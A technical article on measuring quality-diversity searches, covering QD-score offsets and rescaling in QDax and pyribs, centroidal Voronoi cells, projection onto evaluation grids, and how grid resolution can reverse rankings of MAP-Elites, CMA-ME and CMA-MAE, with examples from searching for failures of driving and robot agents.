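QDax, a library that runs quality-diversity searches on graphics chips and similar hardware, adds the offset to the fitness of each filled cell. According to its documentation, the offset should keep the score positive and make it increase with the number of individuals. Users have to supply the value, which is zero in the basic example on QDax's front page in 2026. Copying that value into a task with negative fitness produces the falling scores described above.

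Pyribs subtracts its offset instead, so the user enters the lowest expected fitness, including its minus sign. In reply to LemonPi, a maintainer explained that empty cells do not receive the offset, and that the score never falls as long as no solution has a fitness below the offset. According to pyribs' *Releases*, version 0.5.0 added the normalized QD-score to the archive statistics. The changes listed for versions 0.8.0 to 0.12.0 (October 2026) do not alter the offset rule. Version 0.12.0 added plots of how fitness is distributed in an archive, including one with the same shape as an archive profile.

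Flageat and colleagues rescale fitness by its minimum and maximum, so that each elite contributes between 0 and 1. The three conventions give different numbers for the same elite. Suppose that fitness runs from −300 to 0 and an elite has a fitness of −100:

| Convention | Contribution of an elite with fitness f | Setting for this range | Contribution at f = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an offset b | f + b | b = 300 | 200 |
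| Subtract an offset o | f − o | o = −300 | 200 |
| Rescale by minimum and maximum | (f − min) / (max − min) | min = −300, max = 0 | 0.67 |

The two signs are easy to confuse. If someone enters 300 as the offset in pyribs, the elite contributes −400, and every filled cell lowers the score by at least 300.

These sources also define coverage differently. QDax reports the percentage of cells filled, while Flageat and colleagues use the number of filled cells. The driving archive has six of its 16 cells filled, so its coverage would be 37.5% in QDax and 6 under Flageat and colleagues' definition.

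### Where to put the zero

The safest offset is based on the lowest fitness that any test could have, but that value may be unknown. Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) faced this problem in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*. They searched for terrains that are difficult for a walking robot, and ran the robot 20 times on each. The robot receives penalties for leaving its course, stumbling or hitting the ground hard. A terrain's fitness is the average of these penalties minus their standard deviation, minus up to 2 more points if the robot's pelvis hits the ground in some runs but not in others.

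They describe their offset as the minimum possible fitness, but set it to 20 because the lowest fitness during the search was close to −20. The fitness formula has no obvious lower limit. Suppose a robot has a total penalty of 100 from stumbling in one run and no penalties in the other 19. The average is 5 and the standard deviation about 22, so the fitness is about −17. If the penalty in that run were 200, the fitness would be about −34, and storing this terrain in an empty cell would lower the QD-score even with the offset.

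The final archive for Cassie, a two-legged robot, held 930 terrains with an average fitness of about 4.7. Their fitness adds up to about 4,400, and the offset adds 18,600, or 81% of the total score. The offset gives new cells much more weight, since filling about 38 of them with terrains of average fitness raises the score as much as making all 930 existing terrains one point harder. That would take about 198 new cells without the offset.

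The offset also affects how much mild and unpredictable terrains add to the score. A terrain that the robot crosses with almost no penalty has a fitness near 0 and adds about 20 points, not far below the 24.7 of an average terrain. The terrain with one bad run in 20 adds only about 3. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues had a good reason to give such terrains low fitness, since they wanted tests that fail in the same way each time. But a tester who cares about rare accidents would want a different fitness function, because changing the offset cannot change which of the two terrains scores higher.

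### Rescaling by the lowest and highest fitness

Rescaling fitness by its minimum and maximum removes negative values without requiring a choice of offset. The result depends on which minimum and maximum are used. Flageat and colleagues use the archive's own minimum and maximum in the formula in the main text of their paper, but their appendix assumes a fixed interval that contains every fitness value from all the variants being compared.

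When fitness is rescaled by each archive's own minimum and maximum, adding a worthless elite can raise the QD-score. Suppose an archive holds elites with fitness 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. The range is 0.5, so their rescaled values are 0, 0.2 and 1, and the score is 1.2. Now the search fills another cell with an elite of fitness 0. The range becomes 1, the rescaled values are 0.5, 0.6, 1 and 0, and the score rises to 2.1. The new elite adds nothing to the sum, but it lowers the minimum, which raises the rescaled values of the two elites with fitness 0.5 and 0.6.

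Progress can also lower the score. If the search replaces the elite of fitness 0 with one of fitness 0.5, the score falls from 2.1 back to 1.2. If it instead finds a failure of fitness 5 in a new cell, the normalized values of the old elites fall to a fifth of what they were, and the score falls to 1.42. An archive with severities 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 has the same score, 1.5, as one with severities 0, 0.5 and 1.0. When all elites have the same fitness, the formula divides zero by zero.

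LemonPi raised this problem in a request about costs without an upper limit. The pyribs examples measured fitness against the worst possible performance, which works only if that value is known in advance. LemonPi considered using the worst performance so far, but rejected it because a search could inflate the score just by finding a terrible solution. A maintainer replied that the team had not had to deal with unknown limits before, and that working out a solution might be a small paper. The maintainer later pointed to the newly added score offset, and LemonPi thought an empirical bound would be enough.

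An empirical bound fails if a later solution falls below it. The tester can then raise the offset for every archive and recompute all the scores, which requires only S and V. Alternatively, the tester can decide in advance that any solution below the bound contributes zero. Filling a cell then never lowers the score, but the score no longer distinguishes among solutions below the bound.

Kent and colleagues suggest taking the minimum and maximum from the combined results of all the algorithms under comparison. With a common minimum m and maximum M, the score is

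Σ (fᵢ − m) / (M − m) = (S − mV) / (M − m)

This is the score with an offset of −m, divided by a constant that is the same for every archive. Using common extremes therefore removes the faults of scaling each archive separately, but the ranking still depends on m, which any algorithm in the study can change.

Suppose that fitness in archives A and B runs from 0 to 1. Their rescaled scores are then 90 and 80, so A leads. If a third algorithm is added to the study and one of its tests has a fitness of −1, the common range becomes −1 to 1. A now scores (90 + 100)/2 = 95 and B scores (80 + 160)/2 = 120, so B leads because of a test that is in neither archive. Since Kent and colleagues take the extremes from all observations, the test can have this effect without ever having become an elite.

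### Fitness measures in failure search

**Negated reward.** Many agents receive a numerical reward for good performance, and a tester can use minus the total reward as fitness. Suppose a drive earns between −100 for a crash and 300 for a perfect run, so fitness runs from −300 to 100. With an offset of 300, each cell contributes the reward lost relative to a perfect drive, so a perfect drive adds 0 and a crash adds 400. If the tester cautiously chooses 500 instead, a perfect drive adds 200 and a crash adds 600, so three cells with perfect drives add as much to the QD-score as one with a crash.

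LemonPi wanted low costs, so the fitness was negative, and because costs had no upper limit, it had no lower limit. A failure tester wants the agent's cost to be high and can use it directly as fitness. If costs cannot be negative, the sum needs no offset, but without an upper limit on cost, one extreme result can dominate it. A single cell with a cost of 1,000 outweighs 900 cells with a cost of 1. A ceiling chosen in advance prevents this but treats all failures above it as equally severe.

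Regret is the reward that the agent missed by not acting as well as a reference agent would have. If the reference is the best possible agent, expected regret is never negative and needs no offset. In practice, the reference is often another trained agent, which the tested agent sometimes beats, making regret negative. An offset would make those tests count in favour of the search, even though the agent outperformed the reference. Setting negative regret to zero is usually more sensible.

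Zhao and colleagues based their fitness on the failure rate, which is the share of runs that fail. This rate is never negative, so an offset would only give credit to tests that the agent always passes.

If a failure has fitness 1 and a pass has fitness 0, the QD-score is F, the number of failing cells, and the normalized QD-score is the failure coverage. Adding an offset b to the fitness of each filled cell changes the score to F + bV, where V is the number of filled cells. With b = 1, an archive with 50 failing cells out of 100 filled ties with an archive that has 150 filled cells and no failures. If a pass is coded as −1 instead of 0, the score is 2F − V, so every cell with only passed tests lowers it. An offset of 1 is right for this coding because it makes the score 2F, which ranks archives by their number of failing cells.

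### Changes of scale and shape

Multiplying every fitness value by the same positive number multiplies every QD-score by that number and keeps the ranking the same, but only if the offset is multiplied by it too. If a tester expresses the fitness of archives A and B in percent, their sums become 9,000 and 8,000, and the crossover offset moves from 1/6 to about 16.7. An offset of 1, which put B ahead on the old scale, now puts A ahead by 9,100 to 8,160.

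Rescaling one part of a combined fitness measure can change how tests rank, as well as the units. If fitness adds penalties for stumbling and for steering errors, doubling only the stumbling penalty changes which tests count as the worst and may change the elites. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues scaled the penalties differently for Cassie and for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, so QD-scores for the two would not be comparable even with the same offset.

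A non-linear transformation of fitness can change the ranking of archives by QD-score even if it keeps all tests in the same order. Suppose two archives each hold two crashes, at 70 and 10 km/h in the first archive and both at 45 km/h in the second. With impact speed as fitness, the second archive scores higher, by 90 to 80. Energy grows with the square of speed, so with energy as fitness the first scores higher, by 5,000 to 4,050 in arbitrary units. Both archives fill two cells, so an offset would change their scores equally and could not cause or undo this reversal.

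The elites are the same whether fitness is speed or energy, since the faster crash in a cell also has more energy. Standard MAP-Elites would also run the same search, because it only checks which of two tests has the higher fitness. Searches that use the size of fitness differences can behave differently. LemonPi, who was using a method that follows the gradient of the fitness function, considered 1/cost to avoid negative values but decided against it because it would stretch the fitness landscape and lead to very different behaviour.

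Reciprocals also cause problems in failure search, for instance when fitness rewards tests in which a car passes close to a pedestrian. If fitness is 1/distance, with distance in metres, a gap of 1 m has a fitness of 1 and a gap of 1 cm has a fitness of 100, so one very near miss adds as much to the QD-score as 100 cells with gaps of 1 m. A collision has a distance of zero, so its fitness is undefined. Subtracting the distance from a fixed limit avoids both problems. If fitness is 10 minus the distance, and zero beyond 10 m, a collision has a fitness of 10 and a gap of 1 m has a fitness of 9.

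If testers fix these choices in advance and apply them to every archive, some of them cannot change a ranking. These include changing the units of fitness and offset together, dividing by N when all archives use the same grid, and rescaling by a fixed minimum and maximum when the minimum is the value that already counted as zero. With any other minimum, rescaling works like an offset and can reverse the order of archives with different numbers of filled cells. Even when applied to all archives, an offset or non-linear transformation is part of what the score measures, because it determines how much filling a new cell adds compared with finding a worse failure in a filled one. Choosing it before the search at least prevents anyone from choosing it afterwards to favour one archive. For A and B, an offset slightly above or below 1/6 would be enough to determine which ranks higher.

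## Irregular cells and separate evaluation grids

The grids so far have been regular, so each added descriptor multiplies the number of cells. Searches with many descriptors usually use a centroidal Voronoi tessellation (CVT) instead, in which the tester chooses the number of cells directly.

### Building cells around centres

Vassiliades and colleagues construct the cells before the search begins:

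1. Fix the range of each descriptor and pick N random points in descriptor space as provisional centres.
2. Scatter a much larger number of sample points uniformly over the space.
3. Assign each sample point to its nearest centre.
4. Move each centre to the average position of its sample points.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the centres settle, or for a fixed number of rounds.

This applies k-means clustering to points with no real clusters, so the centres end up spread fairly evenly. During the search, each test goes into the cell of the nearest centre. The rest of MAP-Elites stays the same.

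In 2016 Vassiliades and colleagues compared CVT cells with regular grids on a simulated robot that drives to a goal in a maze. The descriptors were the robot's coordinates at points along its path, so they could have as many as they liked. The CVT always had 5,000 cells. The regular grid had 71 bands per descriptor with two descriptors, three with ten and two with twenty. With 50 descriptors, even two bands each would have needed 4,096 terabytes of memory for an empty archive. The table gives the median share of filled cells over 30 runs of 200,000 tests:

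| Descriptors | Cells in regular grid | Filled | Cells in CVT | Filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,041 | 72% | 5,000 | 73% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9% | 5,000 | 46% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 40% |
| 50 | too many to store | – | 5,000 | 38% |
| 1,000 | too many to store | – | 5,000 | 36% |

With 20 descriptors, the search using the regular grid filled about 5,000 cells (0.5%), while the search using the CVT filled 2,000 (40%). The grid's low percentage partly reflects its size, since 200,000 tests could not have filled more than 19% of it. The best robots were about equally good with either kind of cell.

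The methods did differ on a second task, in which a six-legged robot had to walk fast. With six descriptors, the best gait reached 0.47 m/s under both methods. With 24 descriptors, the best gait reached 0.16 m/s with the regular grid, which had nearly 17 million cells, and 0.44 m/s with a CVT of 10,000 cells. After the robot lost a leg, the speeds were 0.15 m/s with the grid and 0.32 m/s with the CVT. Vassiliades and colleagues explain that with as many cells as the grid had, new gaits seldom have to compete with old ones, and the search picks its starting points from a huge archive of mediocre gaits.

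This explanation concerns the number of cells, not their shape. With six descriptors, the regular grid had 15,625 cells, and a larger share of its gaits reached 0.2 m/s on a damaged robot than with irregular cells (21.3% against 13.3%). The comparison is good evidence that being able to choose N freely helps, but not that irregular cells are better in themselves.

### What irregular cells do to the scores

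A coverage of 40% means that the filled cells take up 40% of descriptor space on a regular grid, but in a CVT it means only that 40% of the cells contain a test, because the cells can differ in size. The share of cells filled is close to the share of volume when the centres come from uniform samples, and Hedayatian and Nikolaidis describe such a division as "almost uniform". A tester can estimate the share of volume by sampling new points uniformly over the space and calculating the fraction that land in filled cells.

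The borders also depend on the random start of k-means. In the driving example with six elites, speed ranges from 0 to 80 km/h and distance from 0 to 40 m. If both descriptors are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a CVT with two cells can split the resulting square in half by speed or by distance. Both splits are valid because each centre lies in the middle of its half, and k-means can produce either.

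| Division | Centres | Visited coverage | Failure coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By speed, at 40 km/h | (20 km/h, 20 m) and (60 km/h, 20 m) | 100% | 100% | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 |
| By distance, at 20 m | (40 km/h, 10 m) and (40 km/h, 30 m) | 100% | 50% | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 |

All three failures happened at less than 20 m, so they share one cell when the space is divided by distance but fill both cells when it is divided by speed. Changing the division has a smaller effect with thousands of cells, because some tests gain a cell of their own while others lose one. An archive with only 20 failing cells could still easily gain or lose a few.

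The number of cells and the descriptor ranges are therefore not enough to reproduce a coverage figure. In the library dignea, for instance, the division also depends on the number of sample points and on a random seed, which is 42 by default. Users can supply ready-made cell centres instead, and sharing these is the surest way to let others count the same cells.

The units also matter, because "nearest" depends on how each descriptor is scaled. If the tester skips the rescaling and uses km/h and metres, the space is 80 units wide and 40 high. K-means then cuts the longer side, which divides the space by speed and gives a failure coverage of 100%. If the log records distance in centimetres, the space is 80 by 4,000, so k-means divides it by distance and failure coverage is 50%. Changing the units has no such effect on a regular grid with a fixed number of bands, because the borders scale with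 the ranges.

Some searches without cells have the same weakness. *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) uses plain distances between unscaled descriptors. This does no harm in its robot tasks, where both descriptors have the same range, but it would in a driving test whose descriptors combined speeds with distances.

### Taking the centres from data

Uniform samples are a poor choice when most combinations of descriptor values are impossible. Uniform sampling assumes that the descriptors are independent, as the review *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) explains. In a maze, almost all uniformly sampled paths would have the robot jumping from one side to the other, so Vassiliades and colleagues sampled only paths on which it moved at most two units per time step. Coverage then refers to plausible paths, so it can be much higher than with uniform centres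 even if the search has found nothing more.

Another option is to sample from observed tests, which gives crowded regions more cells. Suppose there are two descriptors, with 90% of the observed tests spread evenly over one half of the space and 10% spread evenly over the other. With many well-placed centres, the density of centres is roughly proportional to the square root of the density of samples. The 9 to 1 ratio of samples therefore becomes a 3 to 1 ratio of centres, and the crowded half gets 75% of the cells. A search that fills this half and finds nothing in the other has 75% coverage, compared with 50% on a regular grid. If the tester skips the clustering and uses randomly chosen observations as centres, coverage is about 90%.

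This can be a serious drawback for failure search. Centres sampled from ordinary driving mostly fall in regions of ordinary driving, so a rare but dangerous region, such as high speed close to a pedestrian, may have only a few cells. A search could miss all of them and lose very little coverage.

*Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the items in a dataset as the cell centres. In one task, a search arranges triangles into pictures, and each picture goes to the dataset image it most resembles. The search filled 99.8% of the cells when the centres were 1,000 handwritten digits, and 72% when they were 1,000 pictures of clothing. Tjanaka and colleagues think coverage was so high for the digits because they look fairly alike, so small changes to a picture are enough to move it to another cell.

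In a harder task, the cell centres were 10,000 landscape photographs, and the search had to generate a hiker's face to suit each one. The paper's method filled 3.77% of the cells. Two versions of MAP-Elites had higher average coverage, 7.5% and 5.1%, but their results varied so much that the difference was not significant. Both reached this coverage by giving the image generator inputs far outside the range it was trained on, which incurred heavy fitness penalties.

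A test can fill the CVT cell with the nearest centre, however far away that centre is. Unless the software checks the limits, the crash at 159 km/h from the earlier example would go into one of the cells at the upper end of the 0–80 km/h range.

### Scoring on one competitor's cells

The obvious choice for a shared evaluation grid is the one on which MAP-Elites has searched, but this gives MAP-Elites an advantage.

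Suppose that MAP-Elites has filled every cell of a large grid with two descriptors. Its coverage on that grid is 100%. Now shift the scoring grid by half a cell in both directions, so that each new cell overlaps a quarter of each of four old ones. If an elite is equally likely to lie anywhere in its old cell, it misses a given new cell that overlaps its own with probability 3/4. All four elites miss the new cell with probability

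(3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.32

If we ignore the edges, the same archive now covers only 68% of the cells. If all elites have the same fitness, the QD-score also falls by 32%. A method that stores the same number of tests without a grid can have similarly reduced scores from the start, because it has no rule that keeps one test for each scoring cell.

Sorting every method's full log, instead of the final archives, avoids the loss. MAP-Elites still has some advantage because it builds on every test that fills a new cell, which is what the coverage score counts. This may have helped it in the comparison by Mazouni and colleagues, who scored all four methods on the MAP-Elites grid.

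*Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) addresses this bias by doing without cells. It maintains a population of fixed size and compares each solution with the few nearest solutions that have higher fitness. It keeps the solutions furthest from their fitter neighbours, along with any solution that has no fitter one in the population.

Each method's population was sorted into cells with randomized centres for scoring. MAP-Elites searched on one random set of cells and was scored on another. An "optimistic" version used the same cells for both, to give an upper limit on what a grid-based method could score. The difference between the two versions measures how much MAP-Elites gains from being scored on its own cells. Dominated Novelty Search significantly outperformed MAP-Elites on two of three walking tasks, both of which had regions that the robot could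 not reach. On the third, where the grid fitted the space well, the two methods did about equally well.

### What projection repairs and what it leaves open

Projection sorts a search's results into cells that the search did not use. Only the best solution in each evaluation cell counts, so a method cannot raise its score by packing many solutions into one good region. Projection also gives every method the same denominator for coverage. The tester still has to choose the evaluation cells, their range and which solutions to project.

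Janmohamed and Cully (2025), in *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces*, searched for robot controllers that balance several aims, such as speed and low energy use. They projected their archive, which has no cells, onto a grid of 512 cells to score it, and compared their method with a grid-based one that had used the same grid during its search. On two standard tasks, their method covered significantly fewer cells. Its combined score for quality and diversity was about the same on one task and about twice as high on the other.

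They suggest that projection may have caused some of the empty cells, and that their archive also tended to lose solutions near the edges of the space. The archive could hold up to ten solutions per scoring cell, so it probably lost much less to projection than the 32% in the example above. Scoring the grid-based method on a second grid as well would have shown how much it gained from being scored on its own grid.

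The same study shows why the range matters. In one task, a four-legged robot could walk in any direction, and the descriptors were the coordinates of its final position. Janmohamed and Cully estimated from earlier runs that the robot could get about 60 units away along each axis. They ran the grid-based search with limits of ±20, ±60 and ±80, and scored all three on a grid with limits of ±60. Coverage and scores were lower with ±20 and ±80 than with ±60. About 44% of the ±80 search grid lay outside the reachable square. The search with limits of ±20 did not fully explore the space, and an evaluation grid with the same limits would not have shown the gap.

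Projection is essential when a method learns its own descriptors. In *Vector Quantized-Elites*, Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis (2025) trained a neural network that turns raw data, such as a picture of a robot's final position, into descriptors and supplies the cell centres. The descriptors and centres change during the search, so coverage of the learned cells would be useless for comparing methods. For a mobile robot, they instead scored every method on squares of floor. For a robot arm, they calculated a million possible poses and clustered them with k-means. The evaluation centres therefore reflect what the arm can do, but they are denser where the calculation produced many poses.

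Searching with the same descriptors used for scoring did not always produce the highest QD-score. MAP-Elites, which searched with these hand-made descriptors, had the highest QD-score in an open room. In an L-shaped room, where MAP-Elites had no information about the walls, the method with learned descriptors had the highest QD-score and much better coverage.

A tester must also decide whether to count everything a search has found or only what it has kept. Each time Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues record the scores, they empty the evaluation grid and sort only the current population into it. This suits someone who wants a final collection of gaits. But in failure search, a crash remains a valid finding even if the search later drops it to make room for another test, so testers would do better to keep one evaluation grid throughout the run and add every test to it.

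If researchers project only the final archive onto a separate grid, the archive's size limits the result. Calamita and colleagues ran Dominated Novelty Search on a walking task with room for 1,024 or 4,096 solutions. Projected coverage was 77% with the smaller archive and 99.99% with the larger one, even though the search ran for 10,000 generations with the smaller archive and only 4,000 with the larger. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis likewise found that a rival method covered slightly more cells than theirs partly because it had stored more solutions, although its solutions were concentrated in a smaller region.

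Projection doesn't remove the offset's effect on the QD-score either. On a robot-arm task, Calamita and colleagues used an offset that made the projected QD-score match coverage to within one part in ten million. With that offset, the QD-score was effectively proportional to coverage, and would have been on any evaluation grid.

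## Experiments that run the same search at different resolutions

The division into cells determines how a finished search is scored, and recounting the same results on a different grid can change which of two searches leads, as it did for A and B. If the search itself uses the cells, they also determine which tests it keeps and therefore which it alters next. Suppose a driving search has one speed band from 40 to 60 km/h and finds a crash of severity 0.9 at 42 km/h and another of severity 0.6 at 58 km/h. MAP-Elites discards the less severe crash, so it never alters that test. With narrower bands that separate the two crashes, it keeps both, and altering the second may lead to crashes at higher speeds. To measure how cells affect the search itself, researchers have to run it again on a different grid.

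### A ranking that reversed

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Differentiable Quality Diversity*, ran such an experiment to resolve a contradiction. A method called CMA-ME had beaten MAP-Elites in the 2020 paper that introduced it, but in their own experiments on a harder version of the same task it did hardly any better. They compared three methods:

- **MAP-Elites** adds random noise of a fixed size to an elite.
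- **MAP-Elites (line)** adds noise and also moves the elite along the line that joins it to a second elite, by a random multiple of the distance between them.
- **CMA-ME** draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the most useful ones. Candidates that fill new cells rank first, in order of fitness, followed by those that beat an elite, in order of improvement. If no candidate in a batch changes the archive, the method restarts from a randomly chosen elite.

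In the linear projection task, each candidate is a list of 1,000 numbers. The two descriptors are sums of these numbers, with each number contributing between −5.12 and 5.12. Random candidates cluster in the middle of descriptor space, and a search reaches the edge only if all the numbers in a sum are at their limits. Fitness is either the sphere function, which has one peak, or the Rastrigin function, which has many.

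The 2020 experiments had used lists of 20 or 100 numbers, 2.5 million evaluations and a grid of 500 by 500 cells. The new ones used 1,000 numbers, 10,000 iterations and 100 by 100 cells, so any of these changes could have caused the different result. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore repeated their own experiment on the finer grid. For the sphere, the results were:

| Method | Coverage, 100 × 100 | QD-score, 100 × 100 | Coverage, 500 × 500 | QD-score, 500 × 500 |
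|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 1.17% | 1.04 | 2.86% | 2.37 |
| MAP-Elites (line) | 14.32% | 12.21 | 5.82% | 4.96 |
| CMA-ME | 1.21% | 1.08 | 7.74% | 6.82 |

These QD-scores are normalized, with a maximum fitness of 100. The line variant covered almost twelve times as many cells as CMA-ME on the coarse grid, but CMA-ME covered a third more than the line variant on the fine grid. The standard errors of the coverage figures were at most 0.07 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With the Rastrigin function, CMA-ME covered 1.76% of the coarse grid against 11.79% for the line variant, and it again overtook both variants of MAP-Elites on the fine grid.

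### How much of the change is counting

If the descriptor limits stay the same, each coarse cell contains exactly 25 fine cells, so by the earlier proof, recounting a fixed set of candidates on the fine grid cannot raise coverage. The coverage of MAP-Elites and CMA-ME did rise, so both must have searched differently on the fine grid.

The proof also limits what the results could have been if a search had run on one grid and its full log had been scored on the other:

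| Search grid | Scoring grid | MAP-Elites | MAP-Elites (line) | CMA-ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 100 × 100 | 1.17% | 14.32% | 1.21% |
| 100 × 100 | 500 × 500 | at most 1.17% | at most 14.32% | at most 1.21% |
| 500 × 500 | 100 × 100 | at least 2.86% | at least 5.82% | at least 7.74% |
| 500 × 500 | 500 × 500 | 2.86% | 5.82% | 7.74% |

CMA-ME's search on the fine grid therefore reached at least 7.74% of the coarse cells, more than six times as many as its search on the coarse grid. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also ran CMA-ME on the coarse grid for a million iterations instead of 10,000, but coverage reached only 6.03%, still less than the fine-grid search achieved.

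For the line variant, the limits are too wide to show whether the search changed. It filled about 1,430 coarse cells in one experiment and 14,550 fine cells in the other. The same solutions that fill 1,430 coarse cells could fill anywhere from 1,430 to about 35,800 fine ones, so the lower coverage with fine cells may be entirely due to the change in cell size.

The limits also leave open which method would lead if somebody recounted both fine-grid searches on the coarse grid. If CMA-ME's candidates lie close together and the line variant's are more scattered, the line variant could still cover more coarse cells. The experiment shows that CMA-ME searches better with fine cells than with coarse ones, but not that CMA-ME with fine cells beats the line variant on every scoring grid.

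### Steps that are too short for the cells

Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute CMA-ME's poor result on the coarse grid to its restarts. When cells are large, the candidates in a batch tend to fall into cells that already hold better solutions. If none of them changes the archive, CMA-ME restarts and loses its information about promising directions. Its next batch adds random noise to a single elite, which is almost what MAP-Elites does. This fits the near-identical results of the two methods, which filled about 121 and 117 coarse cells.

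A rough calculation shows how short the steps are. If each descriptor sums half of the 1,000 numbers, it ranges from −2,560 to 2,560, so a cell is 51.2 wide on the coarse grid and 10.24 wide on the fine one. Suppose that just after a restart, CMA-ME changes each number by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The 500 changes partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √500, or about 22. A typical candidate moves less than half a cell on the coarse grid but about two cells on the fine one.

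The line variant can take longer steps because two elites may be many cells apart. This is probably why it did much better than the others on the coarse grid.

A grid of 100 by 100 cells is fine enough for some tasks. On a simulated robot arm with 1,000 joints, where the descriptors are the position of the arm's tip, CMA-ME covered 56.95% of the cells after 10,000 iterations, the line variant 35.79% and MAP-Elites 8.06%. Turning one joint near the base swings the whole arm, so a small change can move the tip a long way. After a million iterations, the line variant had caught up, with 62.73% against 62.48% for CMA-ME. How the methods rank can therefore depend on the task and the evaluation budget as well as the resolution.

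### Thresholds that rise slowly

Fontaine and Nikolaidis later changed the algorithm itself. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) introduced CMA-MAE, which Zhao and colleagues have since used to find environments in which robot models fail. CMA-ME compares each candidate with the elite in its cell, whereas CMA-MAE compares it with a threshold t that starts at a chosen minimum fitness. If the candidate's fitness f exceeds t, the search counts an improvement of f − t, and the threshold moves part of the way towards f:

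new t = (1 − α)t + αf

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 1, the threshold rises to f, and the method behaves much like CMA-ME. If α is 0, the threshold never changes, so the method ranks candidates by fitness alone, like an ordinary optimiser.

Suppose that α is 0.1, the threshold starts at 0, and a search for crashes lands in the same cell four times:

| Crash | Severity f | Threshold before | Improvement f − t | Threshold after |
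|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.161 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.161 | 0.639 | 0.225 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.575 | 0.282 |

In CMA-ME, only the first crash would change the archive. In CMA-MAE, the later crashes also count as improvements, each smaller than the last. A crash of severity 0.7 in an empty cell counts as an improvement of 0.7, which is slightly less than the second crash in the old cell but more than the third. The search therefore explores a promising cell for a while before moving on. This helps on a coarse grid because the search can still get a direction from a batch that lands entirely in one cell.

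The second crash also replaces the first in the search's own archive, although the second is less severe. A tester therefore needs to compute the QD-score from a separate archive that keeps the best test in each cell.

CMA-MAE's slowly rising threshold also helps when fitness records only whether the agent failed. In CMA-ME, a second failure in a cell is no improvement on the first, so a batch of such failures gives the search no guidance. In CMA-MAE, repeated failures in a cell count as smaller and smaller improvements, so failures in rarely visited cells rank higher. The longer journal version, *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing: Theory and Experiments* (2025), lists difficulty with flat fitness as one of CMA-ME's three main limitations. The other two are that it performs poorly on low-resolution archives and tends to switch too early from improving fitness to exploring.

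*Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* tested the methods at 25 resolutions and presented CMA-MAE as largely unaffected by resolution. The 2021 experiments compared only two grids, so they do not show where between 100 and 500 cells per side CMA-ME overtakes the line variant.

Changing the number of cells also changes how CMA-MAE's learning rate works. On a finer grid, each cell receives fewer candidates, so its threshold rises more slowly. The CMA-MAE paper gives a formula to correct for this. If the candidates are shared evenly among the cells, moving from N₁ to N₂ cells requires a new learning rate α₂ such that

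1 − α₂ = (1 − α₁)^(N₂/N₁)

A rate of 0.01 on a 100 by 100 grid corresponds to about 0.22 on a 500 by 500 grid. If a tester keeps 0.01 on both, each cell's threshold still takes the same number of visits to rise, but a region of the same size holds 25 times as many cells on the fine grid. The search can therefore stay in a promising region for many more visits, so the experiment changes the search's behavior as well as the cell size.

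The journal version adds reinforcement learning tasks, where the goal is to find programs that choose actions well. These tasks are closer to agent testing than sums of numbers are, but the goal is still to find good agents rather than tests that make an agent fail.

### Evidence from other tasks

*Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026) comes closest to testing the missing combinations of search grid and scoring grid. It ran searches with fine and coarse cells, and sorted the molecules they generated into fine and coarse archives for scoring. The QD-scores on the coarse archives were "qualitatively identical" to those on the fine ones. A variant of MAP-Elites that optimises several properties at once did especially well, in both its fine and coarse versions, on the properties that ordinary MAP-Elites ignored. The ranking of methods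 can therefore stay the same across resolutions, at least when the differences between them are large. Similar-looking curves are weaker evidence about the ranking of methods whose scores are close.

The ranking of algorithms on benchmark functions may also not hold on a practical problem. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Evolving Model Rockets* (2025) ran MAP-Elites, CMA-ME and CMA-MAE 30 times each to design model rockets. CMA-ME filled significantly more cells than the other two throughout the search. CMA-MAE, which was designed to improve on CMA-ME, did not differ significantly from MAP-Elites in filled cells or QD-score. The grid, the algorithm settings or the rocket problem could explain these results.

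Hedayatian and Nikolaidis varied resolution less directly, by increasing the number of descriptors from four to eight and then 16 while keeping 10,000 cells, so that each cell spanned more of every descriptor's range. They compared their cell-free method, SQUAD, with versions of CMA-ME and CMA-MAE that also use the gradients of the fitness and descriptors. The methods with cells did slightly better with four descriptors, but SQUAD did better with eight and 16. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis attribute this largely to the cells becoming too sparse to guide the search.

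Their experiment cannot isolate the effect of cell size, because more descriptors also make the task harder in other ways. The evidence on QD-score is also weaker than that order suggests, because the gradient version of CMA-MAE did not differ significantly from the best method with eight or 16 descriptors. With 16, this was mainly because its results varied so much between runs.

Tuning can also favour one resolution. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) used 10,000 cells for two benchmarks and 40,000 for a third. On the first two, it selected the settings, including the initial step size of several methods, that gave each algorithm the highest QD-score. A step size that works well with 10,000 cells may be too large or too small with 250,000, so researchers would have to retune the algorithms to compare them fairly at another resolution.

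### From benchmarks to agents under test

The 2021 study shows that changing only the number of cells can reverse the ranking of two methods, so a benchmark result with 10,000 cells is a poor basis for choosing a method to use with 250,000. However, none of these experiments searches for failures of a trained agent.

The mechanism should apply to agent testing too, because it depends on how far an alteration moves a test relative to the width of a cell. Testers can check this in a short trial run by counting how often an altered test lands in a different cell from its parent. If altered tests almost never leave their parent's cell, the cells are probably too large for a search that relies on small steps.

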